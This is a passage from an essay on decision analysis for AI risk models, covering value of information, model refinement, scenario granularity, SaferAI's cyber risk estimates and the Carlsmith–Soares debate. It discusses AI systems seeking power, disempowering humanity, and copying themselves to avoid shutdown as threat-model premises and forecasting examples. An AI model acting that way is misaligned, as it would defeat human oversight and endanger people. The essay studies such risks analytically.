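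He then asks how expensive research could be before it stopped being worthwhile. At that price, the best option after the research, with the cost of the research added, is exactly as cost-effective as the best option before it. Let c be the cost of an option and r the amount by which it reduces the yearly probability. With "before" and "after" marking the best option at each stage, his formula is:

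Value of perfect information = E[c(before) × r(after) ÷ r(before) − c(after)]

Barrett illustrates this with three threats: asteroids, dark comets that telescopes can easily miss, and nuclear war. One measure is to track asteroids and deflect any that threaten the Earth, which costs $7.5 billion and does nothing about the other two threats. A second measure is to stockpile a year's food for everyone, which costs $1.8 trillion but helps against all three. The table shows how much each measure reduces the yearly probability of catastrophe per $1 billion spent.

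| Measure | Nuclear war in scope | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid tracking and deflection | 4 in 100 million | 4 in 100 million |
| Food stockpile | 10 in 100 million | 0.2 in 100 million |

The stockpile is more cost-effective than asteroid tracking only if the analysis includes nuclear war. Perfect information is worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. Barrett meant the inputs only as illustrations, and his probability for nuclear war is very rough, but this reversal is a useful warning for anyone modelling a single threat from AI. A safeguard such as vetting customers may look like poor value against biological weapons alone but good value once the model also includes cyberattacks.

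Barrett also says that research can have positive value by his formula even when the best option stays the same. Standard EVPI would be zero, and it is hard to see what the money would be buying. The explanation seems to lie in the algebra. An earlier step of his derivation uses only averages:

average r(before) ÷ average c(before) = average r(after) ÷ (average c(after) + value of research)

If research doesn't change which option is chosen, it leaves that option's average cost and average effect unchanged, so the value of the research must be zero. Barrett reaches his final formula by replacing a ratio of averages with an average of ratios. He justifies this by saying that the operations are linear and the variables uncorrelated, but division is not linear, so the two quantities can differ.

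Suppose the only available measure costs $40 million and reduces the yearly probability of catastrophe by either 0.1 or 0.3 percentage points, with equal chances. Research cannot change the choice. But if an analyst draws r(before) and r(after) independently, the ratio between them can be 1, 1, 3 or ⅓, which averages 1⅓. The formula then values the research at $13.3 million, although the developer would buy the same measure and prevent the same expected harm without it. If the analyst uses the same draw for both, every ratio is 1 and the formula correctly values the research at zero.

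This quirk may not explain Barrett's own results. With nuclear war left out, his simulation gives a 99.9% chance that asteroid tracking is the better option, so perfect information would hardly ever change the choice. The remaining 0.1% could still account for the full $400 million value of that information if the stockpile's advantage in those cases averaged $400 billion, which is possible for a project costing $1.8 trillion. But that value depends on Barrett's assumption that budgets are no obstacle. Someone with $10 billion to spend could not buy the stockpile, so they would gain nothing from learning that it was the better option.

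Cost-effectiveness also can't be used to decide whether the safeguards are worth buying, because doing nothing has a cost-effectiveness of zero and any measure that reduces the risk beats it. The rule can help someone choose between two safeguards, but it would recommend the developer's $40 million safeguards however small p was, so evidence about p could not change the choice. To decide whether to buy them, the developer needs at least a rough estimate of what the catastrophe would cost. At the current average probability of 0.67%, the safeguards are worth buying if the catastrophe would cost more than about $7.5 billion, so the developer only has to judge whether the cost is above or below that figure.

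## What further work on the model is worth

A developer can improve its decision by gathering new evidence, for example through a capability test or a study of attackers. It can also refine its threat model using what its staff already know, by thinking harder about a probability or looking for options that nobody has listed. Refinement takes expert time, so the developer needs to estimate how much it would improve the decision. In *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, Poh and Horvitz (1993) call this expected improvement the expected value of refinement (EVR).

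### What an analyst can refine

Poh and Horvitz distinguish quantitative, conceptual and structural refinement of a model. Quantitative refinement improves the model's existing probabilities or the values of the outcomes. Conceptual refinement divides an event into finer ones or adds an option. Structural refinement changes whether the probability of one event depends on another.

Their example is a host deciding whether to hold a party outdoors or indoors. Thinking harder about the chance of rain would be quantitative refinement. Separating drizzle from downpours, or considering the porch, would be conceptual refinement. Making the chance of rain depend on wind speed would be structural refinement. Similarly, the developer in the worked example could reconsider p, look for a cheaper safeguard, or let the chance that its safeguards fail depend on the attackers' skill.

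Poh and Horvitz also treat the value of information as a special case of structural refinement, because gathering evidence changes what a choice depends on. If the host phones a weather service before choosing, the choice now depends on the forecast.

### Calculating EVR

Before doing the work, an analyst doesn't know what expected loss the refined model will give for each option, but can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Let m(a) be that expected loss for option a. Then:

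EVR = minₐ E[m(a)] − E[minₐ m(a)]

The formula has the same form as EVSI, with the refined model's output in place of a study's result. Poh and Horvitz's version maximizes utility instead of minimizing loss.

The first term, the expected loss from choosing now, assumes that the analyst's current estimates already include whatever they expect the refinement to show. An analyst who expects another week's work to raise p from 0.3% to 0.4% on average should use 0.4% now. EVR counts only changes the analyst can't predict.

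For the party, Poh and Horvitz use a scale on which the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 | 1 |
| Indoors | 0.67 | 0.57 |

If the chance of rain is π, the party has an expected score of 1 − π outdoors and 0.57 + 0.1π indoors. The two are equal at π = 0.43 ÷ 1.1 = 0.391. The host's current estimate is 0.4, so the party should be indoors, with an expected score of 0.61.

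Suppose the host believes that careful thought would lead to a final estimate somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. There is a 45% chance that the estimate would fall below 0.391, and the host would then move the party outdoors. The average gain in those cases is 0.05:

EVR = 0.45 × 0.05 ≈ 0.023

Knowing for certain whether it will rain would be worth 0.258, about eleven times as much, because careful thought only improves the host's odds.

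Poh and Horvitz also value other refinements of the same party example, but some of their printed results contain arithmetic mistakes. With their inputs, splitting rain into drizzle and downpour is worth only about 0.0008. The host already expects a score of 0.62 at that stage, and no result of the split could raise either option above 0.63.

The split also exposes a mistake in the host's original estimates, and EVR leaves out the benefit of correcting it. The host had given an outdoor party in the rain a score of 0, as if all rain were a downpour. After imagining drizzle, which scores about 0.1, the host raises the expected score outdoors from 0.60 to 0.62 and now prefers to be outdoors. The figure of 0.0008 excludes this improvement because the formula starts from the host's corrected estimates. In practice, much of the benefit of refining a model may come from finding such mistakes, so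 a calculated EVR can be too low.

The value of learning p doesn't include the value of finding new options, so analysts need to estimate the two separately. Poh and Horvitz report that no structural refinement can be worth more than EVPI, which was $22.4 million a year for the developer, but a new option can be. If the developer could get the same protection for $10 million instead of $40 million, it would save $30 million a year. If its staff think a month's search has a 20% chance of finding such a measure, the search has an EVR of $6 million.

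### When to stop

The net value of a refinement is its EVR minus the cost of the work and any extra cost of running a more complex model. Poh and Horvitz think the running cost is usually negligible compared with the cost of people's time, but that a consultant might also count frustration as a cost. The analyst works out the best amount of time to spend on each possible refinement and chooses the one with the highest net value. The analyst stops when every available refinement has a negative net value for any amount of time spent on it.

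If the search for a cheaper safeguard costs $500,000, its net value is $5.5 million, so the developer should go ahead.

Each refinement changes the value of the next, so an ideal plan would compare every possible sequence of refinements, but there are soon too many to compare. Poh and Horvitz therefore suggest a shortcut in which the analyst values each refinement as if it were the last, carries out the best one and repeats until none has a positive net value. They admit that the assumption behind this shortcut is "typically invalid".

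The shortcut can stop far too early when several refinements together could change the decision but no single one could. Suppose the developer's bad case, p = 2%, arises if one of three routes to the catastrophe is much easier than it looks. At most one route is easy, and each has a 10% chance of being that one, so the bad case still has a 30% chance. For $2 million, the developer can model any route in enough detail to find out whether it is easy. The developer would drop the safeguards only if the chance of the bad case fell below 21%.

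| Routes modelled | Chance of the bad case if none of them is easy | Choice in that case | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.2% | Keep the safeguards | $0 |
| Two | 12.5% | Drop the safeguards | $10.4 million |
| Three | 0% | Drop the safeguards | $22.4 million |

Modelling only one route is worth nothing, because the developer would keep the safeguards whatever it found. Each route therefore has a net value of −$2 million when considered alone, and a developer using the shortcut would stop. But the developer could instead plan to model the routes in turn and stop as soon as it found an easy one. It would certainly pay for the first route, and there is a 90% chance it would pay for the second and an 80% chance it would pay for the third. The expected cost is $5.4 million, so the plan has a net value of $17 million a year.

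Poh and Horvitz suggest looking two steps ahead when each step on its own has a negative net value. That would solve the problem here, but looking two steps ahead would not be enough if there were six possible routes with a 5% chance each. Ruling out two of them would still leave the chance of the bad case at 22.2%, and the developer would have to rule out a third before changing its choice.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* proves that one-step stopping is optimal when each refinement is worth less than the one before and the gains shrink towards zero. The example doesn't meet this condition, because its successive gains rise from $0 to $10.4 million to $12 million. Threat models are likely to produce rising gains too, since one easy route can be enough to justify a safeguard, while dropping the safeguard may require ruling out several routes. An analyst should therefore value the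 remaining refinements together as well as separately before stopping.

### Error terms inside the model

To use EVR, an analyst needs a list of possible refinements and some idea of what each might change. *When is a model good enough?* (Strong and Oakley, 2014) starts instead from the ways the existing model could be wrong. Strong and Oakley developed their method for health economics, where analysts can rarely check a model's final output because nobody measures the lifetime costs and health of the same population under two competing policies. Analysts can rarely check the final output of a catastrophe model either.

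*Overcoming structural uncertainty in computer models* (2014), a summary from the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, describes how to calculate the value of learning a model's errors exactly. The analyst divides the model into parts, each with an output that someone could in principle observe, and asks whether each part would produce the true output if given the true inputs. If it might not, the analyst adds an error term with a probability distribution, which should be wide because judgements about a model's errors are crude. The analyst can then calculate the value of learning the error terms in the same way as for any other unknown.

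Strong and Oakley loosely interpret the result as an upper bound on the value of improving the model. Someone who knew every error term could correct the model's structure perfectly, but a real improvement would usually introduce new inputs that the analyst would also be unsure of.

An earlier application, in Strong, Oakley and Chilcott's *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models* (2012), concerned a scheme in which doctors prescribe exercise. Their model gave the scheme an average net benefit of £247 per person and a 77% chance of being worth its cost. In his doctoral thesis of the same title, Strong (2012) added 48 error terms to this model, most with a standard deviation of about 5% of the quantity they corrected, and the chance fell to 66%.

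The most important errors were in the part of the model that calculated how many people would get each disease. It assumed that the proportion of people who kept exercising stayed constant. When Strong changed the model so that people gradually gave up exercising, the net benefit fell to £71. This was a large correction, but the scheme still had a positive expected net benefit, so the recommendation would have been the same.

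Strong had ranked those errors by how much they contributed to the spread of the results, which is a poor guide to whether they affect the choice. In a second case, he therefore calculated the value of learning the model's errors. He used an old model of HIV treatment that compared zidovudine alone with zidovudine plus lamivudine. Patients had fixed yearly probabilities of progressing through two stages of infection to AIDS and death. The combination cost about £45,400 more per patient and added 3.86 years of life, so each extra year cost £11,749.

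Strong set the value of a year of life at £12,000 to make the decision a close one, and examined three possible errors separately.

| Possible error | Cost per extra year of life | Value of learning the error terms, per patient |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of death changes over time | £11,769 | £7.86 |
| The combination becomes less effective | £12,409 | £110.21 |
| A patient's earlier history affects what happens next | £11,744 | £699.06 |

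When he valued a year of life at £30,000, learning the true value of any input or error term was worth almost nothing, because the combination was clearly the better choice.

Strong concludes from the £7.86 that the simple model is good enough with respect to the changing risk of death. He compares this figure with the value of learning the model's inputs, such as £193 for the size of the treatment effect. That comparison is a sensible way to decide what to work on first, but Poh and Horvitz's rule is to compare the £7.86 with the cost of the improvement. If the decision affected 10,000 patients, £7.86 each would come to £78,600, which might pay for a better model.

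Allowing for the possible loss of effectiveness reversed the choice before anyone improved the model. Strong expected that ignoring this loss made the combination look better than it was, so including it raised the cost of an extra year of life above £12,000. An analyst who gives every error term an average of zero will miss this effect. For a threat model, the average should allow for omitted pathways.

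The £699 partly reflects how little Strong assumed about the effect of a patient's history. He allowed for a wide range of possible errors, and a wider range generally makes learning the errors more valuable. This is why the method is better at showing that a model is good enough than at showing that it isn't. If the value is small even with a wide range, the analyst can stop working on the model. If it is large, Strong recommends either thinking harder about the errors or rebuilding that part of the model.

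The developer could use an error term to check its assumption that the safeguards reduce p by 80%. At the average p of 0.67%, the safeguards are worth their cost if the true reduction is at least 60%. If the developer thinks the 80% figure could be wrong by up to 20 percentage points in either direction, learning the exact error would be worth nothing on its own, because the safeguards would be worth their cost anywhere in that range. If there is instead a one-third chance that the reduction is 40% and a two-thirds chance that it is 100%, the average is still 80%, but learning the true figure would be worth $4.4 million a year, because the developer would drop the safeguards if the reduction were only 40%.

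Strong and Oakley's bound holds only if analysts make the error terms wide enough, and analysts are often too confident. The bound also leaves out new options, because an error term corrects only the results for options already in the model. The method works best when each part's output is observable. Analysts can count ransomware attacks, but they have little evidence for judging the error in an estimate of how many people would release an engineered virus.

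Some doubts about a model's structure are specific enough to include in the model. Bojke, Claxton and colleagues compared methods for handling such doubts on four health models in *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*. They concluded that a method can inform a decision about further research only if it adds the doubt to the model as a parameter. For example, a developer who is unsure whether thieves could run a stolen system without its specialised hardware can add the probability that they could. Error terms are more useful when the analyst suspects that part of the model is wrong but can't name the alternative.

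### A model of the modelling

All these calculations need probabilities for what a better model would show. Those probabilities come from a model of the modelling process, and someone could ask whether that model is good enough too. Strong meets the same difficulty when he asks what a model is worth before anyone has built it. He gives a formula but leaves open whether anyone could supply the inputs without building the model.

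Poh and Horvitz replied that experienced analysts already have strong intuitions about which refinements are worth making. They suspected that these judgements would be fairly stable for familiar kinds of problem, and suggested that automated model-building software could collect statistics on the results. They had not yet tested either idea. The National Research Council's figure for failed groundwater models is roughly the kind of statistic they had in mind. A developer could start its own record by noting how far each refinement moved the estimate and whether it changed the choice.

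A rough estimate of EVR is often enough, because the developer only has to compare it with the cost of the work. The search for a cheaper safeguard costs $500,000 and would save $30 million a year if it succeeded, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1.7%.

The decision is still difficult when some plausible estimates of EVR are above the cost of the refinement and others are below it. An unnecessary refinement wastes only what was spent on it, whereas stopping too soon could leave a catastrophe much more likely than it needed to be, which is a reason to do one more refinement. But the same reason will apply again after that one, so the developer should also limit the total spent on refinements.

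### Refining the values

A developer can refine the price it puts on a catastrophe. Suppose the board thinks that long reflection would change its figure from $10 billion to either $5 billion or $15 billion, with equal probability. It would keep the safeguards at $15 billion but drop them at $5 billion, because they would then prevent an expected loss of only $26.8 million a year and dropping them would save a net $13.2 million a year. The reflection therefore has an EVR of $6.6 million a year. If the board instead expected to settle on either $8 billion or $12 billion, it would keep the safeguards either way and the EVR would be zero.

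*Learning the Value of Value Learning* has a stronger result for a different kind of reflection, in which people divide an option into finer versions and consider how much they value each. In its main example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. They assume one person's gain must be the other's loss until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

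Under the theorem for a single decision-maker, dividing the best option in this way has a strictly positive expected value if three conditions hold. Thinking must take no time or other resources, the option's current value must equal the average value the person expects its versions to have after reflection, and there must be some chance that the versions differ in value. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than their weighted average.

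For example, "add the safeguards" might mean that the AI system refuses all questions about viruses, or that it answers them only for verified scientists. Suppose the board has not thought about how much it values the scientists' work, and its engineers are equally likely to build either version. If one version is worth $8 million more than the other, choosing it deliberately gains the developer $4 million on average.

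Reflection produces this gain only if the board would otherwise leave the version to chance. If the engineers would have asked the board which version it wanted before they built anything, reflecting earlier adds nothing. The theorem also leaves out the time reflection takes, so a positive value doesn't mean reflection is worth it.

A related theorem concerns people who hold two values, such as lives and money, and don't know how to trade one off against the other. Dividing an option into more specific versions may reveal one that is better than the alternatives on both values, which they can choose without settling the trade-off. The theorem shows that this has some chance of happening if the person already considers such a version possible. A board that can't agree on the price of a catastrophe might do better to spend a few days looking for such a version than to keep arguing about the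 price.

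## How finely to break a scenario into steps

One common way to refine a threat model is to divide its steps into smaller ones. A model's granularity is how finely its steps are divided. An analyst can always split a step again, but every split adds something to estimate. Splitting can expose mistakes in the original estimates, as it did for the host of the party, but it can also introduce new ones.

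SaferAI had to decide how finely to break an attack into steps when it built the cyberattack models described earlier. Murray and colleagues described its method in December 2025, along with rules for when to stop splitting steps.

### Choosing what to model

The method has six steps. Analysts choose a set of scenarios, then break each one into quantities that experts can estimate. Next they estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents and statistics. Fourth, they choose indicators of what an AI system can do, currently mostly scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a system that could do tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a range of possible yearly damage.

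The first step already involves choosing how finely to divide scenarios. In the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, five levels of attacker, 16 sectors of the economy and seven types of attack made 560 combinations, far too many to model. The analysts kept combinations that were common in the past and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets. They also dropped near-duplicates and scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, which left nine. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, so the analysts could examine whether AI would help attackers take on larger targets.

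The analysts found that a scenario needed a lot of detail before anyone could estimate it credibly, so they covered fewer scenarios in more depth. Because they preferred common attacks, they were also less likely to include new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-written worm. They thought this was acceptable because they were looking only 12 months ahead and new kinds of attack were probably a small part of the total. The same preference would be much riskier in a model of catastrophes, most of which have no precedent.

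### What finer steps gain and lose

Someone estimating the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds has to consider passwords, antivirus software and much else at once. Breaking the attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to judge and easier to match to a benchmark, since benchmarks usually test narrow skills. It also helps defenders see which step to block. But a step can be matched only if a suitable benchmark exists. The cyber study relied on only two, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws, and neither tests how well an AI system can trick employees.

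The first drawback is that a finer model can miss routes that a coarser estimate included. Suppose experts know from past attacks that criminals get into a certain kind of network 30% of the time. An analyst splits this step into two routes, a fake email that works 15% of the time and an unpatched flaw that works 10% of the time. If attackers can try both and the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

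1 − 0.85 × 0.90 = 23.5%

The other 6.5 percentage points come from routes that the split leaves out, such as bribing an employee. Murray and colleagues could have added a term for unmodelled routes, but set it to zero for simplicity.

Finer steps can also lead a model to combine estimates based on incompatible assumptions. For example, attackers might have a noisy method that gets them in 80% of the time but escapes detection only 10% of the time, and a quiet method with those figures reversed. Either method succeeds 8% of the time. But if experts picture the noisy method when estimating the break-in and the quiet one when estimating detection, the model multiplies 80% by 80% and gets 64%, which neither method could achieve. The opposite mixture gives 1%. To limit this problem, Murray and colleagues kept the same experts for a whole model and took all the values in each simulated draw from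 one expert.

The third drawback of adding steps is the extra work. The ransomware model has ten quantities, and each expert had to estimate them at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. One more step would add five estimates per expert in each round, or 90 in all for nine experts over two rounds. A single model can take a month of part-time work because it needs so many estimates. The analysts also had to approach 43 people to recruit the nine experts.

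### Small errors in a long chain

Suppose the developer in the worked example, whose switch point is p = 0.5%, now estimates p by breaking the scenario into five steps, all of which must succeed.

| Estimated chance of each step | p | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 30% | 0.24% | No safeguards |
| One at 40%, four at 30% | 0.32% | No safeguards |
| All five at 35% | 0.53% | Safeguards |
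| All five at 40% | 1.02% | Safeguards |

The choice changes if the estimate for each of the five steps rises to 34.7%. Few experts could reliably tell a 30% chance from a 35% chance of something that has never happened, so a developer with these estimates should not base the choice on the 0.24% alone.

Whether the errors cancel matters more than how many there are. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and the probability estimate for each is typically off by a factor of 4/3, the difference between 30% and 40%. If the errors are independent, some will offset others, and the product of the estimates will typically be off by a factor of about 1.9. If all five err in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of 4.2. Splitting the scenario therefore helps when experts would make a larger error by estimating its overall probability directly. It helps much less if one mistaken belief, for instance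 about how skilled the attackers are, affects every step.

Shared causes create a problem even when each estimate is correct on average. Imagine that attackers are equally likely to be weak, with a 20% chance at every step, or strong, with a 40% chance. The average at each step is 30%, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 0.24%. But the true probability is:

½ × 0.2⁵ + ½ × 0.4⁵ = 0.53%

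That is more than twice as high and above the switch point. The analyst went wrong by using 30% for every step. Attackers who have completed the first step are more likely to be strong, so their chance of completing the second is 33%, and by the fifth it is 39%. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right answer.

Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume that the previous step has succeeded, but people may find it hard to adjust their estimates enough. An analyst can instead model the attackers' skill separately and estimate the chain once for weak attackers and once for strong ones. This adds only one uncertain quantity and helps more here than splitting the five steps into ten.

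### When to stop splitting

Murray and colleagues generally keep splitting a scenario into steps until an expert can estimate each step and the model includes all the ways AI could affect the scenario. The table combines their general rules with those they used for cyberattacks.

| Situation | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| A step is too complex for an expert to estimate | Split it |
| AI affects two parts of a step differently | Split it |
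| Records show how often a step succeeds but not how | Keep it whole |
| Nobody knows which method the attackers would use | Keep it whole |
| A step almost always succeeds | Keep it whole |
| A split would send attackers down different later paths | Avoid that split |
| Something helps the attackers but is not essential | Leave it out |
| An earlier step already covers the same way of failing | Leave it out |

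The analysts also saved work by not estimating AI's effect on any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success. Even perfect AI could multiply the chance of such a step by at most 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18. This is sensible for one step, but three steps at 85% each have a 61% chance of all succeeding, and perfect AI could raise that to 100%, a relative increase of 63%. So an analyst should check how large the combined effect could be before leaving these steps out of the estimate.

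None of these rules takes the decision into account, so a developer could also ask how far a step's estimate would have to move to change it. If the other four steps are at 30%, the fifth would have to reach 62% before the safeguards became worthwhile. If everyone who understands that step puts it between 10% and 50%, splitting that step alone cannot change the decision. The developer should apply the same test to several steps together, because the table of estimates shows that a rise of five percentage points in each of them would be enough.

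### Can a reviewer catch a bad estimate?

More steps mean more chances for a mistake to get through. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by sending a cybersecurity expert a ransomware model with twelve probabilities. They had falsified three of them and rewritten the supporting reasons to match. The expert objected to all three false probabilities.

| Step | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
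|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Not likely to be a significant obstacle |

This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors, and the analysts had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. Without that warning, a reviewer might not have objected to an estimate that seemed only "a little high". The analysts published only his comments on the false estimates, so readers cannot tell how often he would have objected to a genuine one.

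The size of the errors matters as well as their number. The two inflated estimates and the deflated one partly cancel, so accepting all three would have lowered the estimated chance of a successful attack by about 39%. Correcting only the inflated ones would have lowered it by 72%. Reviewers with limited time should start with the estimates that could change the final result most. In a chain of steps, these are often the low estimates, because they have the most room to rise.

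### What the detailed cyber models found

AI raised the estimated damage in seven scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI could write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical system that could do every task in the two benchmarks.

The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The estimators thought the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the model without AI, which lowered the averages. The second explanation is unrelated to how useful AI is, so part of the apparent fall may have come from how the analysts collected the estimates.

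These estimators were language models, because human experts estimated AI's effects only for ransomware against a small company. In that scenario, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities.

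The analysts may have added detail to the wrong part of the model. They split the chance of success most finely because it was the most complex part and the most useful for choosing defences. But splitting an attack into more steps would do little to show how many criminals would attempt it or how much damage each attack would do. It might help more to divide the damage into ransom, repairs and lost business. The case for this is not overwhelming, because across the nine models the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total.

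Murray and colleagues warn against using the numbers directly for decisions. This warning would still apply to a more detailed version, because two of their simplifications would remain however many steps the scenario was split into. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, and that defenders do not improve their defences in response.

### Six premises and a 5% risk

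A well-known estimate of the risk from advanced AI shows how the number of steps can become part of the dispute. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that advanced AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future. He considered systems that can make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or scientific research. He gave each premise in his argument a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

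| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
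| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith published this estimate in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises can shift the result that much. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five would raise the product from 5% to 12%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to 40%.

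The first premise's probability is the most out of date. Raising it to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives an overall probability of 7.9%. The later probabilities might need to rise too, because the earlier these AI systems arrive, the more time they have to cause a catastrophe before 2070.

Carlsmith discussed three reasons why a chain like this might mislead. People may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, so they treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the final probability. And the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

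Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the second point in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If someone's estimates all tend towards 50%, multiplying them across six premises gives about 1.5%, and across three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Critics of such arguments call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Carlsmith tried to guard against bias from the length of his six-premise argument by also writing a version with three premises. He gave these probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again produced a total of about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence that the length did no harm, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He admitted that the exercise did little to remove possible biases. A better check would be to give the long version to one group and the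 short version to another, and compare their answers.

Soares assigned the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall, which is 17 times Carlsmith's figure. Both used three premises, so the number of steps cannot directly explain the gap, although any bias in Carlsmith's original six estimates may have carried over into his three. Most of the gap comes from the second and third premises, which concern how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people would fail to contain the consequences. Splitting the premises further might show where the two disagree, but could not by itself show who is right.

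In reply to the general objection, Carlsmith pointed out that a short argument can hide necessary conditions. His comments on Soares's critique give the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who estimated that as a single event would probably greatly overestimate its probability. He thought analysts should divide an argument where its parts are truly separate. If one underlying cause drives several premises, he thought they should make that cause a separate premise, which is the same remedy as estimating weak and strong attackers separately.

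Soares preferred to write the case for survival as a chain too. If humanity needs several things to go right, multiplying their probabilities will make survival look unlikely, just as Carlsmith's chain made catastrophe look unlikely. Someone who produces both chains has to reconcile them. For example, a developer might estimate a 0.24% chance of catastrophe from five steps at 30% each, then notice that its safety also depends on five protections that each have a 90% chance of holding. If the protections are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. The two figures are compatible if a single failed protection seldom leads to disaster, but the developer should be able to explain why it seldom does. Carlsmith similarly pointed out that humanity might survive even if some things on Soares's list go wrong.

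Carlsmith agreed that his figure was a lower bound, because it left out catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He would have added a percentage point or two for them.

### More detail than the data could support

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by risk to guide government spending on biodefence. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each event in an attack, such as the terrorists' choice of target and agent. Separate models then calculated the casualties.

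DHS asked for an independent review, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), which found mathematical mistakes that had corrupted the results, needlessly complicated probability models, and "fidelity far exceeding existing data". Five members of the review committee wrote in a shorter article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), that the epidemic models needed inputs nobody had measured for any of the agents, even anthrax. The analysts had to fill the gaps with broad assumptions, which made the results look more precise than they were.

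All this detail did not help officials choose between protective measures. The assumptions were hard to see, and users could not easily test alternative scenarios or compare ways of reducing the risk. A much simpler model that compared two vaccines or two ways of detecting an outbreak could have been more useful.

Parnell and colleagues also objected that the assessment multiplied many small probabilities and so made each threat look insignificant. They argued that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the same method would have multiplied a small chance that al-Qaeda would choose the World Trade Center by a small chance that it would use planes. Dividing a risk among many targets does make the risk to each one look small, but the parts still add up to the original risk if the model includes every target. The division misleads people only if they judge each part separately or leave some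 out.

Their deeper criticism was that the assessment treated terrorists' choices like earthquakes, as events that happen with some probability, whereas terrorists look for the option that serves them best. Suppose they have ten possible targets, and an attack would succeed 60% of the time against two of them and 5% of the time against the rest. If they chose at random, an attack would have a 16% chance of success, and bringing one of the weak targets up to the standard of the strong ones would lower this to 10.5%. But terrorists who know the targets' weaknesses would attack the other weak one, and their chance of success would stay at 60%. A model with finer steps would still make the protection look worthwhile if it treated the choice of target as random. The same mistake is possible in a threat model of AI misuse, because criminals can switch to whichever system has the weakest safeguards.

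The committee concluded that DHS should not base later assessments on this one or extend it to chemical, nuclear and radiological threats. Parnell and colleagues recommended that DHS set up a senior panel of outside experts, involve the people who would use the results, and model terrorists as intelligent adversaries. They described three techniques for modeling terrorists this way. In each, analysts work out which attack would best achieve the terrorists' aims instead of asking experts how likely each attack is.

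DHS received a draft of the review in January 2008 and prepared a technical response (DHS 2008) before the final version came out in September. It publicly promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in future updates, which left the department to decide which ones qualified. This also meant continuing to update an assessment that the committee wanted it to stop building on. DHS had already added to and refined the assessment for the 2008 edition, but Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of these changes would have altered the committee's verdict on the method.

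## Which questions about AI risk to answer first

An analyst can avoid some of the wasted detail of the bioterrorism assessment by starting with the catastrophe and asking which smaller questions, if answered, would most change its estimated probability. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried this twice for AI, and uses a formula to score the questions.

### Scoring a question

Let U be the catastrophe and C a "yes" to the smaller question. A forecaster estimates the probability of U, the probability of C, and the probability of U if C happens. The probability of U after a "no" follows from these three, because the probabilities of U after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the current probability of U.

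Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The score is the average distance her estimate will move:

Score = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

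The distance D between a new probability q and an old one p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in statistics:

D(q, p) = q log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

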